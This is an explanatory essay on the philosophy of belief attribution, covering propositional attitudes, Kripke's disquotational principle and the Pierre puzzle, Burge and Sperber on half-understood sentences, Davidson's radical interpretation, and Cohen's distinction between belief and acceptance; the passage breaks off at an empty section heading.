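# Belief Attribution: Whether the Sentences a System Accepts Reveal What It Represents

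## What are belief, assent and representational content?

Belief attribution is the practice of working out what someone believes. Most of the evidence is verbal. People state a sentence, nod at it or tick "agree" on a form, and others conclude that they believe what it says. Anyone who asks a stranger the way and then follows the directions relies on this inference. Psychologists rely on it when they use questionnaires to find out what people think, and those who distrust the answers add indirect measures, such as reaction-time tests. Whether the inference also holds for artificial systems has become a pressing question because large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it, affirm sentences fluently while philosophers still disagree about whether such systems have beliefs at all.

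Philosophers use "belief" to mean the attitude of taking something to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) uses deliberately mundane examples, such as the belief that we have heads or that a coffee mug is on the desk. In everyday English, however, "I believe that..." tends to signal either faith-like conviction or doubt, as the article on belief in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out.

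### Propositions and attitudes

A person who believes something takes a proposition to be true. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, and sentences in different languages can express the same one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* uses the example of Galileo, who believed that the earth moves and might have put it as "La terra si muove". An English speaker who says "the earth moves" has the same belief but uses different words.

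Two people can also use the same words for different propositions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* (2005), Smith looks out of the window in London and concludes that it is raining. Ramirez wakes up in Madrid, remembers yesterday's weather report and concludes that it is raining, but then sees sunshine outside. Both would have said "it is raining", but Smith is right and Ramirez is wrong, so they cannot have believed the same proposition. Anyone who attributes beliefs therefore needs to know the setting as well as the words.

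Belief is one of several stances a person can take toward a proposition. Someone can also hope, doubt or fear that the shop closes at six, or want it to close at six. Philosophers call these stances propositional attitudes. Beliefs and desires differ in whether the attitude has to fit the world or the world has to fit the attitude. If Ann believes that the shop closes at six but it closes at five, she is mistaken. If she only wanted it to close at six, she is disappointed but not mistaken.

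How finely to divide propositions is a difficult question. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker identifies the content of a belief with the set of possible situations in which the belief would be true. This works well for beliefs about ordinary things like shops. But mathematical truths hold in every possible situation, so "1 + 1 = 2" and "the cosine of 0 is 1" express the same proposition, and a child who believes the first already believes the second. Stalnaker responds by treating mathematical beliefs as beliefs about sentences, such as the belief that the sentence "1 + 1 = 2" expresses a truth. Few philosophers have followed him, and many take the problem as a reason to distinguish propositions more finely.

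### Representation and content

A pedestrian who sees a cab coming down the street steps back or hails it. The planning happens inside the pedestrian's head and the cab is outside it, so something in the head has to stand in for the cab. Cognitive scientists call this a representation, an internal state that stands for things being a certain way. Its content is the way things would have to be for the representation to be accurate. In this case, the content is that a cab is approaching. The vehicle is the physical thing that carries the content, perhaps a pattern of firing in some population of neurons. Quite different vehicles might carry the same content, much as chalk and neon can both spell "closed".

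It is hard to explain what gives a vehicle its content, partly because the explanation must allow for error. The article on mental representation in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates this with a toy theory on which a state represents whatever causes it. A red wall in normal light causes a certain state in an observer, and so does a white wall under a hidden red bulb. The theory implies that the state means "red, or white under a red bulb", which is true on both occasions, so the observer can never be wrong.

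The most popular repair appeals to function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, so a heart that stops pumping malfunctions. The philosopher Fred Dretske applies this idea to some marine bacteria, which contain tiny magnets that line up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets steer the bacteria down, away from surface water whose oxygen is toxic to them. On his view, the magnets' function is to indicate where the oxygen-poor water is, so they represent its location, and they would misrepresent it if something turned them the wrong way.

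Dretske does not credit the bacteria with beliefs. He thinks belief requires a connected set of such systems, partly built up by learning and ready to guide behaviour. Representation therefore requires less than belief, which matters to anyone who looks for beliefs inside a brain or a machine. Early stages of human vision, for example, contain representations that nobody counts as beliefs. Carrying information requires even less than representation. The rings in a tree stump track the tree's age, and an onlooker can read it off them, but nothing in the tree uses the rings, so many theorists hesitate to call them representations.

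### Standing beliefs, present judgements and confidence

A standing belief is one that a person has even when not thinking about it. Harry, for example, believes that plaid ties are hideous even while he is asleep or doing his taxes. When he sees a plaid tie and the thought crosses his mind, he makes a present judgement (the literature often says "occurrent belief"). Schwitzgebel, in *Is it Psychologically Possible for the Skeptic to Suspend All Belief*, describes judging as momentarily and explicitly regarding something as true, and adds that it need not happen in words.

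A judgement is an event that usually produces a standing belief, which is a state. For example, a person thinks a question over, concludes that the shop closes at six, and believes it from then on. Jenkins (2018), in *The Role of Judgment in Doxastic Agency*, argues that in such cases judging is coming to believe, rather than a cause of the belief, just as getting married is becoming a married person. But Jenkins also reports that many philosophers think a judgement can fail to leave any belief behind. If they are right, an honest "yes" shows what someone judged at that moment but doesn't establish what they believe afterwards.

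Some beliefs have never been judgements. Hardly anyone has considered whether Ronald McDonald was president of the United States, yet almost anyone would say no at once. The question prompts a new thought, but people can easily derive the answer from other things they believe. Philosophers call such beliefs tacit.

Confidence also comes in degrees, which a "yes" does not express. Degrees of belief usually run from 0 (certainty that a proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true), and people usually measure them with bets. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a restaurant is open and nothing if it is closed. Someone who thinks the restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has a degree of belief p that it is open, where p = 3(1 − p). So p is 0.75, and she should pay at most 75 cents for the ticket.

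Lotteries make it difficult to equate belief with a high enough degree of belief. A woman with one ticket out of ten thousand in a fair draw has a degree of belief of 0.9999 that she will lose, yet many people find it natural to say that she regards the matter as open and does not believe she will lose. The same woman believes that her son is at school, though she is considerably less confident of that, since children sometimes skip school. Philosophers disagree about whether belief and degree of belief are two attitudes or one.

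### Uttering, asserting, assenting, judging

To utter a sentence is only to produce it with its ordinary meaning, whereas to assert it is to claim that it is true. The German logician Gottlob Frege noticed that a sentence can appear inside a longer one without the speaker asserting it. Someone who says "If the shop closes at six, we should leave now" utters the words "the shop closes at six" without claiming that the shop closes then. An actor who speaks the line on stage does not assert it either.

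The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* describes Frege's view that a person normally entertains a thought, then judges it to be true, and then makes an assertion as the outward sign of that judgement. Assent differs from assertion in that somebody else supplies the sentence and the person affirms it, aloud or silently, as when someone answers "Yes" to "Does the shop close at six?" Questionnaires rely almost entirely on assent, so the researcher chooses the wording, which may not be what the person would have chosen. Accepting a sentence is the broadest of these terms and means treating the sentence as true, in speech or in silent judgement, whatever else one does with it.

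Asserting something is plainly connected to believing it. The philosopher G. E. Moore illustrated this with sentences like "It is raining but I don't believe that it is raining." This could easily be true, since people often fail to notice the weather, but it sounds absurd when anyone asserts it. According to Moore, a speaker implies that she believes what she asserts, so the second half of the sentence contradicts what she implied with the first. Liars depend on this implication, which insincere assertions also carry.

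### Where the step from sentence to belief can fail

Inferring what someone believes from what she says can go wrong in four places. Suppose someone asks a neighbour about the corner shop, and the neighbour replies, "The shop closes at six." The obvious conclusion is that she believes the shop closes at six.

She may be insincere. Perhaps she knows that the shop stays open until eight and wants the last loaf for herself. A person's readiness to assent counts toward belief only if she wants to reveal her real opinion. Silence can also mislead. A Muscovite who thought Stalin's purges were wrong in 1937 had good reason to keep quiet. A suspicious listener can't simply assume the opposite of what a speaker says, because a speaker who expects to be disbelieved may tell the truth in order to deceive.

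A speaker may also not understand the words she uses. The neighbour's four-year-old daughter, for example, might sincerely repeat the sentence after hearing it from her mother, even though she cannot tell the time. Stalnaker discusses a child who learns to say "Daddy is a doctor" long before she understands it, and who at some point "half" believes it. At that stage, he says, she can rule out some but not all of the situations in which Daddy is not a doctor. The four-year-old may likewise know that the shop will be shut by bedtime but have no view on whether it closes at six or seven, so her sentence is more precise than anything she believes.

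The claim may also be a working assumption. The neighbour is planning her errands, thinks the shop probably closes at seven, and says, "Right, the shop closes at six, so we go there first." She understands herself and is not trying to fool anyone. She has decided to use the claim as a premise because arriving early is only a small inconvenience. This attitude is called acceptance as policy, and it is common in conversation. In Stalnaker's model of conversation, an assertion that the other speakers don't challenge joins a set of claims that everyone takes for granted, and speakers need only go along with those claims for the purposes of the conversation.

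In the hardest case, nothing is wrong with the statement, but the speaker acts against it. The neighbour has read the notice of the shop's new hours and says "six" sincerely and with full understanding, yet she turns up at half past six three evenings running. Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* describes a similar character, Ben, who reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month. He realises immediately that he needs another route, but he drives toward the bridge on each of the next two mornings. Ben differs from the liar, who never judged her sentence true, the child, who had no judgement as exact as her words, and the planner, who had decided what to assume. He did judge that the bridge was closed, but it is unclear whether he has a standing belief that it is.

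Theories of belief disagree about what it takes for Ben to believe that the bridge is closed. Representationalists hold that believing something means having a representation of it that plays the right role in one's thinking. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of its typical causes and effects, whatever it is made of. Dispositionalists equate believing with being disposed to act, think and feel in the ways typical of a believer. Interpretationists hold that a person has a belief if attributing it is part of the best way to interpret or predict her. Eliminativists deny that beliefs exist and expect a mature science of the mind to drop the word. Apart from eliminativism, these positions can overlap. Jerry Fodor, for example, thought of beliefs as sentences in an inner language and was also a functionalist.

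## When does assent to a sentence show belief in what it says?

When a neighbour says "The shop closes at six", a listener may conclude that the neighbour believes it. Saul Kripke (1979), in *A Puzzle about Belief*, named the rule behind this inference the disquotational principle, because it lets a listener remove the quotation marks from a sentence and put "believes that" in front. In its weak form, the principle is that if a normal speaker of English sincerely assents to "p" after reflection, then she believes that p. The same sentence must replace "p" in both places, and it must not be ambiguous or contain words like "you", whose reference shifts with the occasion.

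Each qualification excludes a different kind of misleading assent. "Normal" requires the speaker to use words and grammar in the standard way, so that she uses "London" to name London. This excludes the four-year-old who repeats her mother's sentence but can't tell the time. "On reflection" excludes slips, inattention and passing confusion. Kripke gives the example of someone who assents to "Jones is a doctor" but not to "Jones is a physician". Either he doesn't understand one of the words or he would correct himself after a moment's thought, and until he does, the principle doesn't apply to him. "Sincerely" excludes lies, acting and irony.

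The neighbour who adopts "the shop closes at six" as a working assumption is a harder case. She isn't lying, acting or joking, and the principle excludes her only if "sincerely" means "giving her real opinion". Ben, who read that the bridge was closed and drove toward it anyway, meets every condition, so the principle counts him as believing that the bridge is closed. This result fits intellectualism, the view that sincere reflective endorsement is enough, or nearly enough, for belief.

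The weak form allows no conclusion from a refusal to assent. Under the strong form, a normal speaker who is not reticent is disposed to assent to "p", sincerely and on reflection, if and only if she believes that p. Her failure to assent then shows that she does not believe that p. The reticence condition excludes people who keep quiet out of shyness, secrecy or politeness.

Both forms concern English sentences, but English speakers also report the beliefs of people who speak other languages. To cover these reports, Kripke adds a principle of translation, which says that a translation of a true sentence is also true. French has its own disquotational principle, so if Pierre sincerely assents to "Dieu existe", a French speaker can conclude "Pierre croit que Dieu existe", and an English speaker can translate this as "Pierre believes that God exists". Kripke thought the weak form, taken in its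 plain sense, was self-evident, but he showed that it leads to trouble.

### Pierre and Paderewski

Pierre grows up in France speaking only French. He hears about a beautiful, distant city and says, "Londres est jolie." Later he moves to an ugly part of London, which he hardly ever leaves, and picks up English from neighbours who speak no French. He learns to call the place "London" and, going by what he sees, assents to "London is not pretty". It never occurs to him that London is Londres, so he stands by what he said in French. The trouble takes only a few steps:

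1. Pierre is a normal French speaker who sincerely and reflectively assents to "Londres est jolie". By the French disquotational principle, "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie" is true.
2. By the principle of translation, Pierre believes that London is pretty.
3. Pierre is also a normal English speaker who sincerely and reflectively assents to "London is not pretty". By the English disquotational principle, Pierre believes that London is not pretty.
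4. So Pierre believes a proposition and also its negation.

This conclusion seems unfair to Pierre. He might be a leading logician who never lets a contradiction pass, and he could still examine his beliefs for years without finding the mistake, because he doesn't know that Londres is London. In a sharper version of Kripke's story, Pierre says in France only that if New York is pretty, Londres is too, and later decides in London that London is not pretty. By the steps above, he now believes both premises of a simple argument that New York is not pretty. But he can't draw that conclusion without committing a fallacy, since as far as he knows the premises concern two different cities.

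We could try to avoid attributing contradictory beliefs to Pierre by withdrawing one of the two belief reports, but each way of doing so faces an objection. Before he moved, Pierre was just like every other French person who says "Londres est jolie", so if later events could show that he never believed that London is pretty, nobody could safely say what any of them believes. It is also hard to claim that he has stopped believing it, since he still repeats everything he ever said in French and insists that he has not changed his mind. Kripke argues against the remaining option, denying that Pierre believes that London is not pretty, by imagining an electric shock that wipes out Pierre's French and all his memories of France. Pierre would then be exactly like his neighbours, who certainly believe that London is not pretty, and losing memories can hardly give someone a new belief.

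The strong form makes matters worse, because it can lead the person reporting Pierre's beliefs to contradict herself even when Pierre does not. Suppose Pierre has seen so little of the city that he declines to say in English whether London is pretty. His beliefs no longer contradict each other. But by the strong form, his failure to assent to "London is pretty" shows that he does not believe that London is pretty, while his assent in French shows that he does.

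Pierre thinks that the city he calls "Londres" is pretty and that the city he calls "London" is not. Kripke accepts this description but points out that it doesn't answer whether Pierre believes that London is pretty. The puzzle remains even if Pierre learned the same facts in both languages, such as that the city is the capital of England and contains Buckingham Palace. He could still suppose that "Angleterre" and "England" name different countries, and that "le Palais de Buckingham", which sounds quite different in French, is a different palace.

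The puzzle also arises with one name in one language, so blaming the translation doesn't help much either. Peter hears about Paderewski the pianist and assents to "Paderewski had musical talent". Later he hears about a Polish prime minister with the same name. Peter doubts that politicians are musical, decides that there must have been two men, and assents to "Paderewski had no musical talent". In fact, the pianist and the prime minister were the same man. Peter therefore has contradictory beliefs according to the disquotational principle, even though no translation is involved.

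Kripke used the puzzle to answer an objection to Millianism, the view, going back to John Stuart Mill, that a name contributes nothing to a sentence except the thing it names. On this view, "Cicero was bald" and "Tully was bald" express the same proposition, because Cicero and Tully were the same Roman. Yet a normal speaker may assent to one sentence and deny the other, and many philosophers took this as a refutation of Millianism. The refutation relies on the disquotational principle, however, and Pierre's case produces the same absurdity without swapping one name for another within a language. Kripke concluded that such cases prove nothing about names for now, because ordinary belief reporting may itself break down in them, and he offered no solution to the puzzle.

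### Attempts to solve the puzzle

Joseph Moore, in *Misdisquotation and Substitutivity* (1999), argues against the disquotational principle with a counterexample, which Frances (2000) retells and criticises in *Disquotation and Substitutivity*. In the example, nobody in a community knows that Jekyll and Hyde are the same man. Nearly everyone uses "Jekyll" for the mild doctor and "Hyde" for the hairy brute who tramples children, but Monica uses the names the other way round. When she sincerely assents to "Hyde is in London", she has the doctor in mind. Her neighbours would naturally report her as believing that Jekyll is in London, and "Monica believes that Hyde is in London" sounds false. If it is false, the principle fails. Kemmerling (2006) takes Moore's lesson to be that the principle can't be applied mechanically and that context has to guide its use.

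Frances compares Monica with Trevor, who uses the names as everyone else does and assents to "Jekyll is in London and Hyde is not in London". "Trevor believes that Hyde is in London" also sounds false, although Millianism implies that it is true. Millians already explain this by saying that Trevor thinks of one man under two guises, as a doctor and as a brute, and that the report misleads people by suggesting that he places the brute in London. Frances argues that a Millian can explain away the intuition about Monica in much the same way, so the case gives Millians no new reason to abandon the principle. People with no stake in Millianism may still take Monica as a reason for caution. But it is doubtful that someone who has two names crossed is a normal speaker, and if she isn't, the principle doesn't apply to her.

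Moore also thought that one could find out what people believe in such cases without relying on assent. He argued that Lois Lane's behaviour around the man in the cape shows that she believes Superman can fly, and her behaviour around the reporter shows that she believes Clark Kent cannot. Frances replies that Peter's behaviour at a concert could equally show that he believes Paderewski has musical talent, and his behaviour at a political rally could show that he believes the opposite. The parallel would hold even if Peter and Lois were dogs, which cannot assent to sentences. Watching what people do instead of what they say therefore does not avoid the puzzle. Pierre and Peter each mistake one thing for two, and that mistake affects their conduct as much as their speech.

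Kemmerling keeps the principle but adds a clause, so that assent shows belief only when conditions are normal overall. The claim that ripe lemons are yellow carries a similar clause, so a lemon painted blue does not refute it. Pierre's conditions are abnormal because he assents to "London is not pretty" but is also disposed to assent to "Londres est jolie". Kemmerling argues that these dispositions cancel each other out as evidence, so nobody who knows about both, including readers of the story, may ascribe either belief to Pierre on the basis of his words alone. His English neighbours have never heard him talk about Londres, so they are justified in ascribing to him the belief that London is not pretty.

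This seems right as a rule about evidence. People who found that a friend praised London in French and criticized it in English would ask him what he really thought. But Kemmerling also thinks there is some reason to suppose that Pierre has neither belief, which is harder to accept. If Pierre has neither belief before the electric shock and shares his neighbours' belief afterwards, then forgetting his French has given him a belief. A rule about evidence avoids this problem, because the shock could change what others are entitled to conclude without changing what Pierre believes.

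Nathan Salmon accepts that Pierre has contradictory beliefs. Salmon (2011), in *A Note on Kripke’s Puzzle about Belief*, treats the weak principle as virtually true by definition but rejects its converse, the claim that people assent to whatever they believe. Pierre is the counterexample, since he believes that London is pretty and won't assent to "London is pretty". Salmon had worked out how this is possible in his book *Frege's Puzzle* (1986). On his theory, belief is a relation between a person, a proposition and a guise under which the person grasps the proposition:

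A believes p if and only if, for some guise g, A grasps p by means of g and BEL(A, p, g).

BEL holds, roughly, when a person is disposed to agree to a proposition p on taking it in by means of a guise g. Let p be the proposition that London is pretty, and suppose that Pierre has one guise for it in French and another in English. BEL holds for the French guise but not for the English one. Believing p requires BEL to hold for only one guise, so Pierre believes p. His silence in English shows only that he withholds belief under the English guise, which is compatible with believing p. This removes the contradiction that the strong form produced.

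Salmon's solution implies that a fully rational person can believe both p and its negation. Kripke had insisted that anyone with contradictory beliefs is in principle able to notice and correct them. In *Illogical Belief* (1989), Salmon replies that this objection tacitly relies on principles that connect rational belief with deductive reasoning. The reply is plausible, since Pierre can only reason from two premises to a conclusion if he can tell that both concern London. But if Salmon is right, a logical person's assent to "London is not pretty" shows only that she doesn't hold the belief that London is pretty under the guise she is using, whereas we would ordinarily take it as good evidence that she lacks the belief altogether.

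David Lewis (1981), in *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, accepts both belief reports but denies that Pierre is inconsistent. He describes a possible world in which Bristol is beautiful, the French call it "Londres", and everything Pierre heard about "Londres" is true of it. London has decayed into slums, and Pierre has ended up there. If someone persuaded Pierre that this was the actual world, nothing about it would surprise him, so all his beliefs are true in that world. But the proposition that London is pretty is false there, so it can't be what Pierre believes, even though the report "Pierre believes that London is pretty" is true.

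Lewis concludes that the words after "believes that" do not always express the content of the belief, though he admits he has no full account of what they do instead. He considers the alternative that content depends partly on the believer's surroundings. On that view the puzzle also disappears, because we have no reason to expect logical skill to reveal a contradiction that lies partly outside Pierre's head.

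Salmon and Lewis disagree about what Pierre believes, but on both accounts the disquotational principle yields a true report that leaves out how Pierre thinks of the city. The omission matters in practice because predicting whether Pierre will recommend a holiday in London requires knowing which language he will be asked in.

### Sentences that people only half understand

Pierre knows what his words mean in each language. But people also hold many sentences true that they understand badly, and it is unclear how much a "normal speaker" has to know. Kripke borrows an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who could not tell a beech from an elm but still used both words with their normal meanings.

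Tyler Burge's *Individualism and the Mental* (1979) contains the best-known case. A man has many true beliefs about arthritis, such as that he has had it for years and that older people often get it. He comes to think it has spread to his thigh, but his doctor tells him that arthritis is by definition an inflammation of the joints. The man gives up his view and asks what might be wrong with his thigh instead, as recounted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Burge's essay collection, *Foundations of Mind*. Burge thinks that until then the man really believed he had arthritis in his thigh.

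Burge then imagines the same man, with the same history and inner experiences, in a community that also uses "arthritis" for certain ailments of the thigh. Course notes from MIT quote him as adding that these people either do not single out arthritis as a family of diseases or have another word for it that laymen seldom use. There, "I have arthritis in my thigh" may well be true, but it does not express a belief about arthritis, because the word means something else. The man would assent to the same sentence in either community, yet he would believe different propositions. Burge concludes that what people believe depends partly on how those around them use words, and that someone can believe a proposition without fully understanding it.

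A sceptic might reply that the patient correctly believes his thigh has some broader kind of ailment and merely mislabels it "arthritis". Burge answers that a man who had only used the wrong label would say he had been right about his thigh all along, whereas this patient accepts that he was mistaken about it. The argument works well for modest misunderstandings but not for extreme ones, as Burge recognises. If a man thinks "orangutan" is the word for a fruit drink, his saying that he drank orangutan at breakfast does not show that he believes he drank an ape.

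The anthropologist Dan Sperber describes how people can hold a sentence true without having a definite interpretation of it. In his example from *Intuitive and Reflective Beliefs* (1997), a teacher tells a girl, Lisa, that there are male and female plants. Lisa knows the difference between boys and girls and can't see anything like it in plants. But she trusts her teacher, so she holds the sentence true and hopes to find out later what it means. According to Sperber, Lisa has a clear belief that what her teacher said is true, and the half-understood claim about plants is embedded in that belief. He calls such beliefs reflective. Intuitive beliefs come from perception and spontaneous inference, and people use them without thinking about why they hold them. Many people's belief in the claims of modern physics is reflective, and so is belief in religious mysteries such as the Trinity, which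 the faithful may never expect to understand completely.

In *Apparently Irrational Beliefs* (1982), Sperber recalls that during his fieldwork in Ethiopia, an excited old man asked him to kill a dragon with a heart of gold and a horn on the nape of its neck. Sperber thought the old man might hold a half-understood idea to be true because he trusted the people who told him, which is no more irrational than what Lisa does. Taken at face value, the request instead suggests a wildly irrational belief about an animal living nearby.

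Burge would probably say that Lisa believes what botanists believe about plants, only with less understanding, because other people's usage fixes the content of her belief. Sperber would probably say that her own mind has not settled on any one proposition about plants. In either case, her "yes" is weak evidence of what she can do with the claim. She would correctly answer a test question about whether some plants are female, but she couldn't pick one out or work out why a lone holly bush has no berries. It takes further questions to find out how much of a sentence someone has understood.

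### When the words are unknown as well

Burge's doctor shares a language with the patient, but Donald Davidson asked how interpretation could begin without a shared language. W. V. Quine had imagined a linguist who must translate an unknown language without a dictionary or a bilingual guide. Davidson's *Radical Interpretation* (1973) concerns a similar interpreter, who wants to know both what the speakers mean and what they believe. She can't work out their detailed beliefs before she understands what they say, and she can't start with the meanings because what people say depends on what they believe.

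Davidson's solution was to start from the attitude of holding a sentence true. This is a kind of belief, but an interpreter can often recognise it before she knows what the sentence means. She may notice that a man named Kurt holds "Es regnet" true at noon on Saturday, when it is raining near him. If Kurt and his neighbours also hold it true on other wet days but not on dry ones, she can hypothesise that "Es regnet" is true, when someone says it, if and only if it is raining near the speaker at the time.

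The interpreter can't work through the language one sentence at a time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that speakers have finite minds but can understand indefinitely many sentences, including new ones. The interpreter therefore needs a theory that assigns a role to each word and derives from these roles the conditions under which any sentence is true. Such a theory also lets her use evidence about one sentence to interpret others that share its words. "Snow is white" and "grass is green" are both true, so their truth alone does not distinguish their meanings. But "snow" and "grass" also occur in many other sentences, and an interpreter who confused them would soon have to attribute strange beliefs about lawns to her speakers.

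Even with a good theory of this kind, an interpreter has to work out two unknowns at once. A person holds a sentence true because of both what it means to him and what he believes, and the interpreter observes only the combined result. Davidson gives an example in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). Ketches and yawls are sailing boats with a small mast behind the main one, but on a yawl it stands further back. A ketch sails past, and a friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may mean the same by "yawl" as everyone else and falsely believe that the boat is a yawl, or he may use "yawl" for ketches and have seen correctly what kind of boat it is. Davidson thinks the second explanation is more plausible if the friend has good eyesight and a clear view.

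The arthritis patient presents the same choice. Burge gives the patient's word "arthritis" its standard meaning, which makes the patient's belief false. An interpreter could instead take the patient to mean something broader by the word, which might make the belief true. Davidson criticised Burge's conclusions about this patient.

The interpreter must start by holding one of the unknowns roughly steady. The principle of charity tells her to assume that the speakers are largely consistent and, by her own standards, mostly right, especially about things in plain view. She can then use what they hold true as evidence of what their sentences mean. Dennett's intentional stance, a strategy of predicting behaviour by treating something as a rational agent, relies on a similar assumption. Davidson thought interpretation required charity. If Kurt's beliefs about the weather might be false on every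 occasion, the interpreter could learn nothing from his holding "Es regnet" true in the rain. Davidson also argued that error can only be understood against a background of true belief. A man who is wrong about what kind of boat is passing must be right about much else, or there would be no reason to think his mistake was about a boat.

The principle of charity is not a reliable guide if it only means making as many of a speaker's sentences true as possible. Kripke traces the principle to Neil Wilson, who first formulated it for proper names, and argues that it gives wrong results there. Suppose nearly everything someone says about Columbus is false of him but true of some forgotten Norseman. She is still talking about Columbus, and is mistaken about him. Kripke makes a related point about Quine's linguist, who hears "Gavagai!" whenever what looks like a rabbit runs by. The local animals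 might belong to a different species that only a zoologist can tell from rabbits. Translating "Gavagai" as "rabbit" would then fit every "yes" and "no" the linguist hears and still be wrong. An interpreter therefore has to consider how speakers learned their words and what prompts their use, as well as whether their sentences are true.

In *On Saying That* (1968), Davidson held that beyond a certain point there is no deciding, even in principle and even with all the evidence, whether a speaker has odd beliefs or means something different by his words. He imagines a man who says that there is a hippopotamus in the refrigerator. When asked about it, the man says that it is round, has a wrinkled skin and costs a dime, and that he squeezes two or three of them for breakfast. By then it is clear that "hippopotamus" is his word for an orange. But he could have stopped at a point where he might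 have meant an orange, or might have meant a hippopotamus and had very odd beliefs about them.

His *The Inscrutability of Reference* (1979) gives a more formal argument about individual words. Suppose every object has exactly one shadow and no two objects share one. An ordinary theory takes "Wilt" to refer to the man Wilt and "is tall" to apply to tall things. A rival theory takes "Wilt" to refer to Wilt's shadow and "is tall" to apply to the shadows of tall things. On the rival theory, "Wilt is tall" is true if and only if Wilt's shadow is the shadow of a tall thing, which is the case exactly when Wilt is tall. If the interpreter reassigns every other name and predicate in the same way, each sentence is true in the same circumstances as before. No evidence about which sentences people hold true could therefore favour one theory over the other.

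Davidson did not think this made belief attribution arbitrary. He compared it to measuring temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius, where the numbers differ but record the same facts. The comparison suits the shadow theory, because the two theories agree about when every sentence is true. It suits the hippopotamus case less well, because one interpretation gives the man a false belief about an animal and the other a true belief about a fruit. Davidson answered that an interpreter who changes what she takes a speaker to mean can compensate by changing what she takes him to believe, so that the whole account fits his behaviour equally well.

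Kripke distinguished this kind of indeterminacy from his own puzzle. Davidson's interpreter may have several correct accounts of a speaker, whereas every account of whether Pierre believes that London is pretty seems wrong.

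## Can someone accept a claim without believing it?

Davidson's interpreter treats holding a sentence true as a kind of belief. A neighbour who plans her errands around "the shop closes at six", though she thinks it probably closes at seven, is an awkward case for this interpreter. L. Jonathan Cohen gave the best-known account of what she is doing. *Belief and Acceptance* (1989) distinguishes the two attitudes, and his book *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992) defines both. To believe that p is to be disposed to feel, when the question comes up, that p is true and its negation false. To accept that p is to follow "a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating that p". A person who accepts p in a given setting reasons from it when she works out how to act or what to conclude, even if p doesn't feel true to her.

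Feeling a claim to be true is hard to define. Alston, in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, points out that it can't require the concept of truth, since a creature without that concept can have beliefs. He prefers to say that the believer feels p to be the case, meaning that p strikes her as how things are, without her deciding anything. Cohen allows that a believer need not always have this feeling, since she may have trouble remembering p, need to concentrate on something else, or have too many relevant beliefs for all of them to come to mind at once.

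### A lawyer, a juror and a scientist

A lawyer who believes that her client is guilty can still accept, for the purposes of the trial, that he is innocent. She can choose to adopt this premise at any time, but she can't choose to believe it. Engel (1998), in *Believing, Holding True, and Accepting*, gives the example that nobody can believe for money that his trousers are on fire. Cohen's distinction assumes that the lawyer can consider the claim without believing it, whereas according to the Spinozan theory she can't consider it without at first believing it.

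The lawyer also accepts her client's innocence only in the courtroom. If he is charged with car theft and later asks to borrow her car, she will decide on the basis that he is guilty. Beliefs don't change with the setting in this way. Engel thinks it would be absurd to say that he believes Hong Kong is noisy on Wednesdays but not on Sundays, unless he had different evidence about the two days.

Cohen also asked whether a jury's verdict declares what the jurors involuntarily believe or what they accept. Suppose a juror has read about the defendant's earlier convictions, and the judge tells her to ignore them. She can't stop them from making his guilt seem more likely to her, but she can choose not to use them as premises. She may be 80 per cent confident that he did it, yet her verdict has to be "guilty" or "not guilty". Acceptance is also all or nothing, because she either uses a claim as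 a premise or doesn't.

In *Trust and the doxastic family*, Engel (2012) describes Keith Lehrer's example of a different juror, a racist who accepts that a black defendant is innocent but believes him guilty. For Lehrer, acceptance comes from reflecting on one's evidence to reach the truth, while belief can arise without such reflection. The juror's "not guilty" therefore responds to the evidence better than his belief does. The lawyer's "not guilty" doesn't depend on the evidence at all, so the two attitudes are different, even though philosophers call both of them acceptance.

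Cohen held that people who accept some premises commit themselves to whatever follows from them, whereas people who believe the premises need not feel that the consequences are true. Dellsén's *Deductive Cogency, Understanding, and Acceptance* supports a similar view with arithmetic. Suppose a scientist believes whatever she is at least 90 per cent sure of, and she is 94 per cent sure of each of two independent hypotheses. The probability that both are true is 0.94 × 0.94, or about 88 per cent, so she believes each hypothesis but does not believe that both are true. If she is 90 per cent sure of each of 22 independent claims, the probability that all of them are true is 0.9²², or just under 10 per cent, so she believes every claim and also believes that at least one is false.

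In the preface paradox, an author stands by every claim in her book but admits in the preface that there are bound to be mistakes. She seems reasonable. But if a critic showed that her claims together implied something absurd, she could hardly deny that she was committed to it. A scientist who explains a result from inconsistent premises also has a problem, since at least one of the premises must be false. Dellsén concludes that what people take as given when they try to understand something must be consistent, but that not everything they believe has to be. This seems a good reason to distinguish acceptance from belief, though it relies on equating belief with a high enough degree of belief, which lottery cases already make doubtful.

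These differences are hard to detect from outside. Alston lists six tendencies that someone who believes that p typically has: to say yes when asked whether p, to feel that p is the case, to believe what she takes to follow from p, to use p as a premise, to be surprised if p turns out to be false, and to act as if p. Someone who merely accepts p lacks only the feeling, though she may show the other tendencies with less confidence, and she accepts what she takes to follow from p instead of believing it. Alston treats spoken assent as the outward expression of acceptance. On this account, the lawyer expresses acceptance when she asserts that her client is innocent, and her listeners need other evidence to tell whether she also believes it.

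The lawyer poses little problem for the disquotational principle, because everyone knows she is speaking for her client. Alston has a more difficult example, a philosopher who weighs the arguments about free will and decides that they favour it. She announces this as her position, defends it against objections and draws conclusions from it, but the opposing arguments keep her from feeling sure. She speaks for herself when she says "We have free will," but whether she believes it depends on how much confidence belief requires. Alston is inclined to think that outright belief leaves no room for doubt, but to keep his discussion simple he follows the usual view that beliefs can be weak or strong. On that view, the philosopher may believe in free will with moderate confidence, in which case her assent would not mislead anyone.

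### Accepting theories, estimates and presuppositions

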